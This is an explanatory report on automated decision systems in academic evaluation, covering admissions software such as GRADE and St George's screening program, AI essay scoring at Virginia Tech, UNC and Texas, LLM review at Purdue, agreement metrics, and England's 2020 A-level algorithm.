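# Automated Decision Systems in Academic Evaluation: Human Judgement, Oversight and Institutional Autonomy

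## What is an automated decision system, and which academic judgements does it enter?

An automated decision system is software that makes, or helps to make, a decision about a person or a piece of work. In academic life, the person is usually an applicant, a student or a job candidate, and the work is an essay, an exam script, a research paper or a grant proposal. Some systems do simple arithmetic on test scores. Others are statistical models trained on a department's own records. The newest are large language models (LLMs), which are AI models trained on huge amounts of text that can read, summarise, score and write documents.

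The Canadian government's definition covers all of these. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which binds federal departments and not universities, defines an automated decision system as "any technology that either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". The word "assists" broadens the definition considerably. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a system that gives an officer a score, a summary or a recommendation counts even when the officer makes the final decision. A tool that filters résumés before the interview stage also counts. Clerical work, such as checking that an applicant has filled in every mandatory field, does not count, and neither do rules that take no judgement to apply, such as a legal age limit.

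On this reading, a program that ranks applicants by their predicted success is an automated decision system, but a portal that refuses an application without a transcript is not. A grade cut-off is harder to classify. The guide also includes simple systems whose rules people based on experience and judgement, which is how a department usually sets a cut-off, so even a spreadsheet could qualify. Grange's *Algorithmically Controlled Automated Decision-Making and Societal Acceptability* quotes a narrower definition from the European Commission, which covers only decisions "without human involvement". Some legal duties depend on that difference. The narrower definition would exclude most of the systems in this field, because a person nearly always signs off on the decision.

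### How people decided before the software

Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan argue in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, that an automated decision system should be compared with a committee and its procedures. Critics and defenders often compare it with one person's judgement instead. Institutions have rarely left admissions or hiring to one person, partly because individuals are inconsistent, and have given these decisions to several people in set roles working under formal rules.

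*GRADE* (Waters and Miikkulainen, 2013) describes in unusual detail how such a committee worked in the computer science department of the University of Texas at Austin. At least two faculty members read every doctoral application, scored it from 0 to 5 and wrote a comment for their colleagues. Doubtful files received up to five readings. The committee then admitted or rejected applicants based on the scores and comments, and also considered which research areas wanted students. Undergraduate admission at selective American colleges relies more on professional staff and on holistic review, which means judging an applicant on the whole file, including essays and circumstances, rather than by a fixed formula. A speaker in Dartmouth's *Admissions Beat S5E7 Transcript* describes a process in which the officer for a region reads each file and breaks it down into its parts before a selection committee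 meets.

Examiners mark against a scheme, and where the result matters, a colleague often marks the work again or checks a sample before a board confirms the grades. Appointment panels read CVs and references, draw up a shortlist, interview the candidates, and debate whom to choose.

Peer review is structured similarly. For its 2027 conference, AAAI (2026), a learned society for artificial intelligence, assigns three reviewers to each paper, rejects papers with sufficiently negative reviews, and sends the rest to additional reviewers. These reviewers cannot see the earlier reviews until they have submitted their own. This guards against anchoring, the influence of a number or opinion seen first on a later judgement. At the large machine learning conferences, the reviews then go to an area chair, a senior researcher who weighs them and recommends a decision. NeurIPS, one such conference, told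 its area chairs in *Refining the Review Cycle* that this judgement "largely determines our program".

Human review was not especially reliable. At Austin, human scores for the same file were within 0.2 points of each other only about half the time. Review was also slow, and it worked only if there were few enough applications for a committee to read. The Austin procedure dates from the early 1990s, when the department received about 200 doctoral applications a year; in 2013 it received 588.

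Undergraduate applications have grown too. In *End-of-season report, 2025–2026*, Hughes, Correa and colleagues (2026) count 10,786,782 first-year applications through the Common App, which lets students apply to many colleges with one form. That is 154% more than in 2016–17. (The figure of 9.4 million, which the US House Committee on Education and Workforce cited in September 2026, comes from a count that stopped at 1 March.) Some of the rise comes from new colleges joining, as membership grew from 701 to 1,146, but applications per member still rose from about 6,100 to roughly 9,400. The number of applicants rose by only 70%, so a large part of the extra reading comes from students applying to more colleges.

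At conferences, the number of authors can also grow faster than the number of qualified reviewers. ICLR (2026), another large machine learning conference, received 19,525 valid submissions and needed 76,139 reviews from 18,054 reviewers. According to ICLR's organisers, about a fifth of the submissions had no author on the reviewing committee. The organisers now limit how many papers a person may submit.

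### Five roles a system can play

Software can prepare a file, sort files by how much attention they need, act as a second reader, recommend a decision, or make the decision itself. One system may do several of these at once. GRADE, the program that Waters and Miikkulainen built for the Austin committee, did four of them within two admissions seasons. The department began using it in 2013 and, as Texas Standard reported, stopped in early 2020.

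GRADE is a logistic regression, a standard statistical model. It turns each file into a list of numbers *x* (grades, test scores, previous institutions, the vocabulary of the recommendation letters), multiplies each number by a weight, and converts the total into a probability of admission:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·x))

The weights *w* come from the committee's decisions on 1,467 earlier applications. The program then converts the probability to a score on the 0 to 5 scale that the professors used.

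Preparing a file means extracting or summarising material for a human reader. GRADE printed each applicant's two strongest and two weakest attributes below their score. It identified them by replacing each attribute, such as grades, with every other applicant's in turn and measuring how much the predicted probability changed. Even this modest help steers readers, because they start from the listed attributes.

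Triage means sorting cases so that some get more human attention than others. In 2013 GRADE divided the 588 files into 27 likely admissions, 148 possible admissions and 413 likely rejections, and the committee had to fully read only the 148 possible admissions.

A second reader is a person or system that scores the same work separately, so that the two scores can be compared. GRADE was used as a second reader in its trial year, 2012, and the professors could not see its output. Each file got one full human review in the first round instead of the usual two, and if the reviewer and the program both favoured rejection, nobody read the file again. The number of human reviews fell by 24%.

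When a system recommends, the person who decides sees its recommendation. In 2013 the Austin reviewers saw GRADE's score next to the file. Reviewers who agreed with the score could leave it unchanged, but those who disagreed had to read the full file and enter a different one. Entering a different score is an override, a human decision that departs from the system's output. The Government of Canada's draft *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) would have departments record overrides and use the record to look for faults in the system.

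A system decides when its output takes effect before any person has judged the case. Essay-marking software decides when its mark goes straight into the student's record. There is little evidence that systems decide in this way in admissions. The House committee's letter mentions reports that some colleges use AI for final decisions, or are considering it, but names no college.

### How triage can settle an outcome

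Waters and Miikkulainen stress that human reviewers formally made every admission decision at Austin, but 362 of the 588 files in 2013 needed only what the department called a check. The reviewer looked at the score from the program, GRADE, glanced at factors it did not take into account, and moved on if nothing seemed wrong. A check took about four minutes, compared with an average of 20 for a full review. The committee then ranked all the files, using human scores where it had them and GRADE's where it did not, so most of the 362 were ranked by GRADE's score.

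The program could not take into account publications, awards or the standing of the people who wrote the letters, all of which matter for a research degree. An applicant with a weak grade average and a good published paper depended on a reviewer noticing the paper in those four minutes. A reviewer in that position is exposed to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which psychologists have studied in experiments.

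Some committee members ignored the chair's instructions and carried out 150 full reviews that the new process did not require. Waters and Miikkulainen report that these reviews altered no outcome. This is mildly reassuring evidence that the sorting did not change who got in, but the reviewers could see the program's score as they read, and the reviews did not cover the files that nobody reopened. GRADE matched the committee's decision for 87.1% of applicants in 2013, but the committee could also see its scores, and a program that rejected everybody would have matched 84.4%.

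Universities triaged applicants before they had machine learning. *Evaluating a Learned Admission-Prediction Model as a Replacement for Standardized Tests* (Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims, 2023) describes a selective American university that sorted its 2019–20 applicants into Top, Middle and Bottom pools by their scores on the SAT or ACT, the standard entrance tests. Staff read every file, but they started with the Top pool and continued until they had filled the class. That pool held 56.6% of applicants and supplied 83.1% of those admitted, so its admission rate was nearly four times that of the other two pools combined.

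It is hard to say how much of that gap the sorting itself produced. Applicants with strong test scores tend to have strong files, and the readers clearly did not just follow the pools, since applicants from underrepresented minorities made up 8.8% of the Top pool and 30.0% of the admitted class. Still, a reader who reaches a Bottom file late in the season may have few places left to offer.

The false positive rate, a standard measure of sorting mistakes, is the share of innocent or negative cases that a test wrongly flags. If a cheating detector has a false positive rate of 1% and a university runs 5,000 honest essays through it, about 50 honest students come under suspicion.

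### Rules, imitation and prediction

The five roles describe a system's place in the process. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan instead distinguish three possible sources of its decision rule.

Some automated decision systems apply rules that people have already written and programmers have translated into code. A department that requires a certain grade average, for example, can use software to apply the requirement to everyone in the same way. This consistency is attractive, but a vague policy leaves the programmer to decide what it means, and the system can be too rigid because applicants can supply only the information the form has a field for. The chapter gives an example from an assessment for state-funded care, in which an assessor recorded that an amputee had no foot problems.

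Where people have decided by informal judgement, there is no rule to program, but a model can learn to imitate their past decisions. GRADE worked this way, as does essay-marking software that learns from teachers' marks. Imitation can reduce differences between markers, but it can also repeat the faults of the old judgements while making them look objective. A model may also produce marks similar to teachers' marks for different reasons. For example, one that rewards sophisticated vocabulary may agree with teachers quite often, because good writers tend to use it, without testing whether an essay is logical or true.

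In the remaining approach, called predictive optimization, the institution picks an outcome it cares about, such as grades at university. A model then learns which features of an application predict that outcome, using data on former students rather than past decisions. The debate becomes which outcome to predict, instead of how much an interview or a test should count. This forces the institution to state a goal, which a committee can avoid doing for decades. But colleges usually have several goals, and they tend to overlook those the chosen outcome leaves out.

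Ilse Brandt, an invented applicant to a doctoral programme, has a grade average of 3.45 out of 4. A bad first year, when she worked nights, lowered her average, but her later grades are excellent. She comes from a college the department knows well, and the head of a laboratory calls her the best research assistant in ten years.

The department's written minimum is 3.5, so software that applies this rule rejects her, and the form has no field for the night shifts. A model that imitates past committees gives her a 65% chance of admission and recommends admitting her, because those committees often accepted applicants just below the minimum when their letters were as good as hers. (She might have done worse if she had come from a college with no history of applicants. GRADE started such colleges at the average admission rate for colleges that had sent two applicants or fewer.) A model that predicts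 first-year grades gives her a 3.2, below the department's cutoff, and rejects her. If the department uses the model to predict who will finish the doctorate instead, her laboratory experience counts for more and she ranks near the top.

These programs all work correctly but compute different things, so someone in the department has to choose between them, preferably before applications arrive. LLMs somewhat blur the distinction between applying a written rule and learning from people's judgements. A department can give an LLM a written list of criteria, but what the model treats as "strong research potential" comes from its training, and so from the judgements of many people who never sat on the department's committee.

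Lee and colleagues ran a real comparison of this sort. They trained a model on the selective university's past admission decisions, without SAT or ACT scores, and used it to select a top pool of the same size as the one produced by the test scores. The model's pool contained more of the applicants whom the university went on to admit, and its demographic make-up was closer to that of the admitted class. However, they judged both pools against the university's own decisions, which the model had been trained to reproduce. The test scores might have done better if the pools had been judged by who later graduated.

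## How has software changed the reading of university applications?

Lee and colleagues judged their model by how well it reproduced a university's past decisions. Admissions staff at a London medical school had applied the same test to a program by 1979. Its scores closely matched those of the school's selectors, but the selectors turned out to be discriminating against some applicants.

### St George's Hospital Medical School

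St George's received about 12 applications for each of its 150 places. It interviewed roughly a quarter of applicants and made offers to about 70% of those, so most rejections happened before anyone had met the applicant. According to *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, a staff member, Dr Franglen, wrote a program to reduce the work of choosing whom to interview. The school also hoped it would make the choices more consistent. Franglen studied how staff selected people and adjusted the program until its scores correlated 90–95% with the selection panel's grades. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection.

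The program took its data from the national application form, which did not ask about race, but it inferred race from the applicant's surname and place of birth. It gave lower scores to women and to people from ethnic minorities, whatever their academic record. The score determined who got an interview, and as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have been denied one purely because of their sex or race. For applicants with low scores, the program made the decision itself, since staff no longer graded their forms.

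Two senior lecturers, Dr A. Burke and Dr J. Collier, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, a public body, in December 1986. Collier (2020) recalls that most of his colleagues ostracised him, and that he was told he had lost any chance of becoming a professor. The Commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. It also criticised the staff, because many did not know what the program contained and those who did had not reported the bias. A minister told Parliament on 29 February 1988 that the school accepted the findings and had revised its admissions procedures (Hansard, 1988). The school offered places to three applicants it had previously turned down.

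The editorial stresses that the program only reflected existing bias. Other schools may well have been worse, since 12% of students at St George's had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School, but the comparison is weak because nobody knew the proportions among applicants. With the software, the panel's prejudice applied to every form, every year, without anyone having to act on it. The program also put that prejudice in writing. The editorial says this proved what had long been suspected about discrimination in medicine. Such proof would probably have been harder to get from a panel's private judgements.

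### GRADE at the University of Texas at Austin

GRADE, the Austin program, did not take applicants' surnames as input. It used grades, test scores, the applicant's research area and a list on which the department's professors had sorted universities into "elite", "good" and "other". In recommendation letters, words such as "best", "award" and "research" counted towards admission, while "good", "class" and "programming" counted towards rejection.

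Waters and Miikkulainen also tried including the statement of purpose, the one document in which applicants explained themselves, but left it out of the scoring because it did not improve the predictions.

Because the highest and lowest scorers got only a quick check, the committee needed 0.62 full reviews per applicant in 2013, down from 2.06 in 2011. Waters and Miikkulainen estimate that this cut the work from 549 hours to 145, a saving of 74%. They left out the 150 full reviews that professors did against instructions, which at 20 minutes each would add 50 hours and reduce the saving to about 64%.

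Most of the saving came from low-ranked applicants, for whom GRADE was also prone to large errors. GRADE's score was within 0.2 points of the human score for 40% of files, while two human reviewers were that close to each other for about 50%. The widest gaps were for applicants whom GRADE scored between 1 and 2 and reviewers scored between 2 and 4. The committee would have rejected many of these applicants anyway, but some may have had publications, which GRADE could not take into account.

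For seven years, few people outside the department knew about GRADE. Then its two creators gave a talk to physicists at the University of Maryland on 1 December 2020. The Register's *Uni revealed it killed off its PhD-applicant screening AI* (2020) reports that Yasmeen Musthafa, a doctoral student in plasma physics, criticised the program on Twitter the day before the talk. During the talk, the Austin department tweeted that it had phased GRADE out, citing the potential for bias. A university spokesperson later said instead that changes in the data and software had made the system hard to maintain. By the university's account, it stopped using GRADE in early 2020, months before the public criticism, so the criticism could not have been the cause. The university declined to say whether applicants had been told about the program.

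Miikkulainen defended GRADE by describing an experiment in which the researchers gave the model each applicant's gender and ethnic origin. The model assigned both a weight of zero, which he took as a sign that reviewers had not used them. The result does not establish this, because GRADE's training method penalises every extra feature and so tends to drop one whose information is already present in others. If referees describe women differently from men, for example, the model's score can reflect gender through the wording of the letters even when gender itself has a weight of zero.

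A more direct test would compare scores between groups of applicants. Manish Raghavan, then researching algorithmic bias at Cornell, told Inside Higher Ed he was surprised that there seemed to have been no such audit. Steve Rolston, then chair of Maryland's physics department, doubted that a human check offered much protection, because a reader who knows the algorithm scored an applicant low will see the file differently.

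### Virginia Tech's second reader

Virginia Tech brought in an AI essay reader for the admissions cycle that opened in August 2025. Applicants write four short essays. Previously, two people scored each essay on a 12-point scale, and a third read it if the two scores differed by more than four points.

Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025) describe a new rule under which one person and an LLM each score an essay, and a second person reads it only if the two scores differ by more than two points. The software has therefore replaced the second human reading of essays on which it roughly agrees with the first reader.

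Virginia Tech (2025) says it lowered the threshold from four points to two "to ensure the highest levels of accuracy". The new threshold is stricter, but it is hard to compare with the old one, which applied after two people had already read the essay. A small gap between scores can also mean very little. If most essays score between 6 and 10, a program that gave every essay an 8 would almost never trigger a second reading.

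LLMs tend to bunch their scores in the middle, at least without training for the task. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026) tested 18 models on 1,000 school essays. The models gave an average of 4.00 to essays that people had scored 6, and 2.15 to essays that people had scored 1. Virginia Tech's model may not have this problem, since it learned from past applicants' essays and the university's scoring guide. If it did, the rule would send many of the best and worst essays to a second person, which is fairly benign, but careless human scores near the middle would go through unchecked.

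Juan Espinoza, the vice provost for enrolment management, put the saving at "at least 8,000 hours", as Gecker reported in *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it* (2025). That roughly matches the time saved by removing one human reading of each essay. Gecker gives a figure of about 250,000 essays at an average of two minutes each, or some 8,300 hours. The previous year's 57,622 applicants would have written closer to 230,000 essays, or about 7,700 hours of reading. Espinoza's estimate dates from before the first cycle had finished, and it does not seem to subtract the time that people spend on disputed essays. Divided among the university's 200 essay readers, the estimated saving is about 40 hours each.

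The university also expected to send decisions in late January, a month earlier than usual. Some of that gain may have come from moving its early application deadline two weeks earlier the same year.

Espinoza argues that the AI is consistent, whereas people get tired and have bad days. This consistency is an advantage over a reader in the fortieth hour of essays. St George's also wanted consistency from its program. But a consistent program that scores some kind of essay too low will do so for every applicant who writes one.

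Other universities with more applicants have kept their human readers. The UCLA Faculty Association's *Straws in the Wind* (2026) reproduces a newspaper report that UCLA, with more than 145,000 first-year applicants, employs over 300 readers, many of them current or retired high school counsellors, and has two people evaluate each student. UCLA's readers may cost far more per applicant, and the report gives no figures for how often they agree with each other. Still, UCLA's example shows that a university can read applications at this scale without the software if it is willing to pay for readers.

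### UNC Chapel Hill's writing score

The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill has used automated scoring for longer and for a narrower task. The Daily Tar Heel's *Documents reveal UNC admissions has used AI to review grammar and writing* (2025) dates its use to 2019. The software, Measurement Incorporated's Project Essay Grade (PEG), scores the writing in an essay from 1 to 4. The university says a person still reads every essay, so PEG takes over assessing the writing and leaves the reader to consider the content.

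UNC supplied scores from its strongest evaluators, and PEG learned which measurable features of an essay, such as vocabulary, sentence structure, grammar, punctuation and length, went with which scores. None of these features shows whether a story is true or worth telling. The student newspaper, The Daily Tar Heel, had identified the company a month earlier in *UNC confirms admissions essays are reviewed by Durham-based company's technology* (2025), which quotes the company comparing its method with the way Netflix makes recommendations.

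Rachelle Feldman, the vice provost for enrolment, said that readers could override the score and that she did not think it would ever settle a decision by itself. Presentations from January 2023, described in The Daily Tar Heel's *UNC uses AI in admissions review process, documents show how* (2025), give a slightly different picture of how much it could matter. Readers were told that the university needed to move 700 North Carolina residents out of the admitted group, move 450 others from the waiting list to rejection and admit 175 more international applicants. They were to consider the automated essay score, along with extracurricular activities and personal qualities, when choosing whom to move.

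Feldman's statement and the presentations can both be true. A score that rarely matters for strong or weak applicants can matter a good deal for those near the admission cutoff, when a reader has to choose several hundred people to move across it and their files look much alike. The presentations do not show how many applicants readers moved because of the score.

UNC budgeted at most $53,000 for the service in 2024–25, less than a dollar per application. Its use became widely known only when the newspaper obtained the documents, although a few students had already seen a computer-generated score after asking to inspect their files. One applicant told the paper she learned of it only after she was accepted, and wished the university had been more open. UNC then updated its website to say that AI programs provide "data points" about essays and transcripts.

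The university has since dropped both of its own essay questions, leaving only the shared Common App essay, according to College Transitions' *2026-27 UNC Chapel Hill Supplemental Essays*, a guide from an admissions consultancy.

### Caltech's interviews and other uses

The California Institute of Technology uses AI to collect new evidence about applicants. Those who submit a research project upload it to a tool called VIVA, and an AI voice then interviews them about it on video. VIVA's maker, InitialView, says the questions are based on the research and students have to answer on the spot. Faculty and admissions officers watch the recordings. The Los Angeles Times reported that VIVA helped screen roughly 10% of Caltech's recent early applicants, and that the university planned to expand its use of AI in 2026.

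Caltech says it is worried about authenticity, since applicants can now get a great deal of help with a research paper from a consultant or a chatbot. Ashley Pallie, who runs undergraduate admissions, told Gecker that the interview shows whether students can "claim this research intellectually" and whether they take joy in it. Questioning seems a reasonable way to test the first. Judging joy is riskier, because a student who is nervous or not used to talking to a camera may show less of it than they feel. At least the people who judge the recording can see the evidence for themselves, unlike a reader who gets only a number.

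Most other reported uses involve preparing files. Georgia Tech has a tool that reads transfer students' transcripts so that staff do not have to type in each course. Stony Brook University has been testing summaries of essays and recommendation letters, partly to help staff spot circumstances such as an illness or a death in the family. North Carolina State University uses AI to summarise data from the application and transcript, but ABC11's *AI is new tool for some universities and colleges* quotes an official there as saying that a person then reads the essay and the whole application. A summary that omits an illness is harder to catch than a mistake in a transcript, which staff can find and correct fairly easily. Summaries also save reading time only if readers sometimes skip the original.

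### What the universities have published

None of the three American universities now using scoring or interview systems appears to have published validation data. Virginia Tech says its researchers trained the model, tested it for accuracy and fairness, and validated it, but its statement gives no figures. The university has not said how often the model and the first reader disagree, or whether they disagree more about some groups of applicants. UNC used PEG to rescore old essays in pilot studies in 2018 and 2019, but the results do not seem to be public. Feldman says PEG's scores are generally more consistent than those of human graders. Caltech has apparently published nothing on whether VIVA can distinguish students who did their own research from those who did not.

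The Austin department did publish, through Waters and Miikkulainen, though their figures measure agreement with the committee and not how admitted students later performed.

*Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (Huang and Wilson, 2025) compared PEG with three LLMs and with human ratings. It used 541 essays by children in the third and fourth grades, so the results may not hold for 17-year-olds writing university application essays. Huang also works for Measurement Incorporated.

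The published work closest to Virginia Tech's system is *Using artificial intelligence to assess personal qualities in college admissions* (2023), by Benjamin Lira and colleagues. Co-author Louis Hickman now leads the Virginia Tech research team. Admissions officers and research assistants read 3,131 short essays about applicants' activities outside class and marked whether each showed any of seven qualities, including leadership, perseverance and a wish to help others. The researchers trained language models on these ratings, then ran the models on essays from 309,594 applicants.

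The models reproduced the human ratings across demographic groups. Their scores also helped predict who would graduate within six years. For instance, students whose essays showed leadership were slightly more likely to graduate, even after the researchers allowed for test scores and demographics. This evidence goes further than any available for GRADE or PEG, because the raters did not control who graduated.

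Lira and colleagues recommended that such models support human judgement rather than replace it, and warned that applicants might tailor their essays to whatever a human or machine reader rewards. Their study is now partly out of date, because the applicants wrote their essays years before chatbots could help them and the models were much smaller than current ones. Equal agreement across groups also does not rule out the problem at St George's, since a model can match its raters equally well for every group and still repeat a bias the raters share.

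Current LLMs make that problem harder to rule out. UNC removes identifying information before it sends essays to be scored, but the text of an essay can still reveal a good deal about its writer. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics* (2025) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to guess whether student writers were native speakers of English. When the model gave a guess, it was right 75–87% of the time. On some sets of essays, its scoring errors for non-native writers were larger when it had identified them correctly. The essays were not university applications, and the result does not show that any admissions system does this, but it is a good reason for a university to publish its scores by group.

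### A recent trial at Purdue

The closest thing to a recent test on real applicants comes from Purdue University, though it was for a summer research programme rather than a degree course. *Using Large Language Models to Support High-Volume Application Review* (Aggarwal, Kobak and Howarter, 2026) describes how the programme replaced its team of human graders with GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model. Eligibility rules, including a minimum grade average of 3.2, first reduced about 3,000 applications to 1,200. The model then scored each applicant's statement of purpose from 0 to 3 on each of six criteria, and had to quote passages from it to support every score. Scoring the whole batch took 4.6 hours and cost $25.

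One coordinator then reviewed the results for 1,200 applicants in about four hours, or about 12 seconds each. The statements ran from about 500 to 2,000 words. The coordinator worked down the list from the highest total score, mostly checking the quoted passages instead of rereading the statements. The quotations made a bad score easier to spot, but they were little help if the model had missed a relevant passage. Aggarwal and colleagues say that human judgement remained central and that the model's scores did not directly produce the shortlist, but a strong applicant with a low score would have depended on the coordinator getting that far down the list and stopping to look.

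The low scores were also the least certain. When the researchers ran two other OpenAI models on the same statements, the three totals differed by about 2 points or less out of 18 for applicants GPT-5.2 had scored 13 or above. For applicants it had scored below 10, the totals typically differed by 4 or more. Some of this disagreement may reflect the weaker models, one of which the researchers judged inadequate for the task.

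Nobody knows how the new process compares with the old one. The coordinator had scored about nine sample statements, and the team adjusted its instructions until the model's scores matched the coordinator's. Agreement on those statements is weak evidence of how well the model scored the other 1,200. The earlier human graders were inconsistent, and reconciling their scores took weeks. Aggarwal and colleagues plan a formal comparison with a panel of human reviewers, and they say an audit of fairness between groups still needs to be done.

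## What happens when software marks students' work?

The Purdue team checked its model against one coordinator's scores on about nine statements. Developers of essay-marking software also test for agreement with human markers, but on a much larger scale. Their older systems learn from human marks too, as PEG did for UNC. Texas uses such software to score its state school tests. It began with 3,000 answers that went through two rounds of human scoring, The Texas Tribune (2024) reported. It trains a separate model for each question.

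An LLM can mark students' work without first being given any marked scripts. A lecturer gives it the question, a marking scheme and a student's answer, and asks for an overall mark or a mark for each criterion. This makes automated marking possible for a class of thirty, where nobody could collect thousands of marked examples. But without marked examples, only the wording of the instructions keeps the model's marks in line with the department's standards, such as what counts as a 65.

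### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of essays on which software and person give the same mark, but this flatters the software. As *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2021) points out, a program could reach 60% or more by giving every essay the commonest mark. Researchers therefore usually report quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). It compares the disagreement between two markers with the disagreement that chance would produce, and it penalises one large gap more than several small ones:

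QWK = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (N − 1)²

Here Oᵢⱼ is the number of essays to which the first marker gave mark i and the second gave mark j, Eᵢⱼ is the number expected by chance, and N is the number of possible marks. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose a teacher gives five essays the marks 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a program gives them 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4. Four of the program's marks differ from the teacher's by one, so the squared differences add up to 4. The total expected by chance comes from pairing each of the teacher's marks with each of the program's. The squared differences for these 25 pairs add up to 60, and dividing by the five essays gives 12. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) is therefore 1 − 4/12, or 0.67. A program that gave every essay a 3 would score 0.

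The usual minimum for using software alongside human markers is 0.70, so the program in this example would narrowly fail, even though it never puts a worse essay above a better one. Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena show in *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric* how easily a result can cross that threshold. Two people had marked each essay in their data. On one set of essays, one type of model reached 0.66 when the researchers used the mean of the two marks as the human score, and 0.74 when they used the sum.

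A high QWK shows only that software reproduces human marks. Those marks may be poor, as at St George's, where the program agreed closely with selectors who discriminated against some applicants. Software can also arrive at the right marks for the wrong reasons. *Machine Learning for Human Learners* mentions a test by MIT researchers in which a marking system gave high marks to gibberish containing key phrases. Students rarely hand in gibberish, so a study of agreement on their essays would have missed this. *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (2020) recommends that developers report both QWK and how their systems handle deliberately misleading essays.

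### England's A-level grades in 2020

An algorithm can also award grades without reading any work. In March 2020, the government cancelled A-levels, the exams that many English students take at 18 before university, because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exam regulator, designed a replacement and described it in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), published on results day, 13 August.

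Teachers submitted the grade they thought each student would most likely have achieved, and ranked the students in each subject. According to Ofqual's executive summary, people are better at ranking students than at predicting their grades, and teachers tend to be optimistic. Their grades would have raised the share of A*s, the top grade, from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%. For most classes, the algorithm therefore kept the teachers' ranking and replaced their grades.

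It began with the results of the school's past students in the subject, over three years in Ofqual's worked example. It then adjusted them for the ability of the current class. Ofqual had sorted students nationally into ten bands by their average result in GCSEs, the exams students take at 16, and calculated how often each band went on to achieve each A-level grade. In the example subject, 36.1% of the top band got an A*, compared with 0.2% of the sixth band. With these rates, Ofqual could predict grades for both the school's past students and its current ones, and use the difference as the adjustment:

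P = c + r(q − p)

For any grade, c is the share of past students who achieved it or better, p is the share that their GCSEs predicted, and q is the share that the current students' GCSEs predict. The factor r shrinks the adjustment if many past or current students have no GCSE record. The result, P, set how many of each grade the school could have, and the algorithm assigned them in the order of the teachers' ranking. A final step set national grade boundaries, which could change the grades of students close to a boundary.

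Teachers rank Leila Marsh, an invented student, first in her class of 20 and expect her to get an A*. None of the school's last 60 students in the subject got one. The class has the same GCSE profile as earlier classes, except that Leila, who is in the top national band, replaces a student from the sixth band. Everyone has a GCSE record, so r is 1.

| Grade or better | Past students (of 60) | Past share | Adjustment (points) | Predicted share | Current students (of 20) |
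|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0 | 0% | +1.8 | 1.8% | 0 |
| A | 3 | 5.0% | +3.7 | 8.7% | 2 |
| B | 15 | 25.0% | +3.9 | 28.9% | 6 |
| C | 39 | 65.0% | +2.7 | 67.7% | 14 |
| D | 54 | 90.0% | +1.1 | 91.1% | 18 |
| E | 58 | 96.7% | +0.2 | 96.9% | 19 |

For Leila to get an A*, the predicted share of A*s has to reach 2.5%, which is half a place in a class of 20. Her GCSEs give her a 36% chance of an A*, but the formula spreads that chance across the class, so it adds only 1.8 percentage points to the predicted share. She gets an A, unless the national step raises her grade. Her record helps the student just below her in the ranking, who gets an A instead of a B. At a school where a tenth of past students had got A*s, Leila would have got an A* without any adjustment.

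Past results are a poor guide for very small classes, so Ofqual made an exception for them. It measured class size as the harmonic mean of the current entry and the past entry, 1 / (0.5/n₁ + 0.5/n₂), which stays low if either number is low. Below 5, students received their teachers' grades. Above 15, the statistical prediction applied in full, and in between the algorithm blended the two. Leila's class has a measured size of 30, so the prediction applied in full. A class of 8 with 24 past students has a measured size of 12, so the teachers' grades get a weight of 30%.

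Because teachers' grades were generous, students in exempt classes had an advantage. About 72% of the schools and colleges entering students for Latin had groups small enough to keep their teachers' grades, compared with 8% for psychology. The share of students who got an A or A* was 19.7 percentage points above the statistical prediction in Latin and 0.5 points above in psychology.

Overall, the algorithm lowered 39.1% of teachers' grades, nearly always by one grade, and raised 2.2%. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) reports that it lowered 45.6% of grades at further education colleges, 41.2% at comprehensives and 33.8% at independent (fee-paying) schools. Compared with 2019, the share of As and A*s rose by 5.4 percentage points at independent schools and by 0.2 at sixth-form colleges. Small classes explain part of this difference, since they accounted for about 8% of entries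 at independent schools and 0.6% at sixth-form colleges. Differences in how generous the teachers had been also mattered.

Ofqual found no evidence of systematic bias against disadvantaged students, but its analysis compared the gaps between groups with those of earlier years, and Leila's lost A* would hardly show up there. Ofqual also tested the method on 2019 results. Excluding schools with fewer than 10 entries, it came within one grade of the actual grades for more than 90% of students in 51 of 55 subjects. Ofqual judged this broadly comparable to the consistency of normal marking, but the test assumed that teachers would rank their students correctly. Unlike marking errors, which can affect any student, the method was also bound to be hard on exceptional students at schools with weak results.

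On 17 August, four days after results day, the authorities reversed course and let students keep the higher of the two grades. The teacher's grade became the final grade for 97.8% of entries. The share of entries graded A or A* rose by 12.9 percentage points compared with 2019. Independent schools kept their advantage under the teachers' grades, with a rise of 17.1 points compared with 9.7 at sixth-form colleges. Ofqual attributes some of that difference to independent schools having more students near the top grades to begin with.

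### Automated scoring in Texas

The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) says that software scores every written answer in the English-language version of STAAR, the state's school tests, and that at least 25% of the answers then go to human scorers. Only people score the Spanish version.

The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* (2024) explains which answers are sent to human scorers. About 10% are chosen at random. Others are sent because they look unusual, for instance if their vocabulary does not overlap with that of the training answers, or if the software's confidence in its score falls in the lowest tenth. Essays of fewer than nine words get zero without a human check. The human scorers do not see the software's score, so they cannot anchor on it, and their score is final. In spring 2024, the state scored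 9,690,388 answers in reading and language arts, and people decided the scores of about 28% of them.

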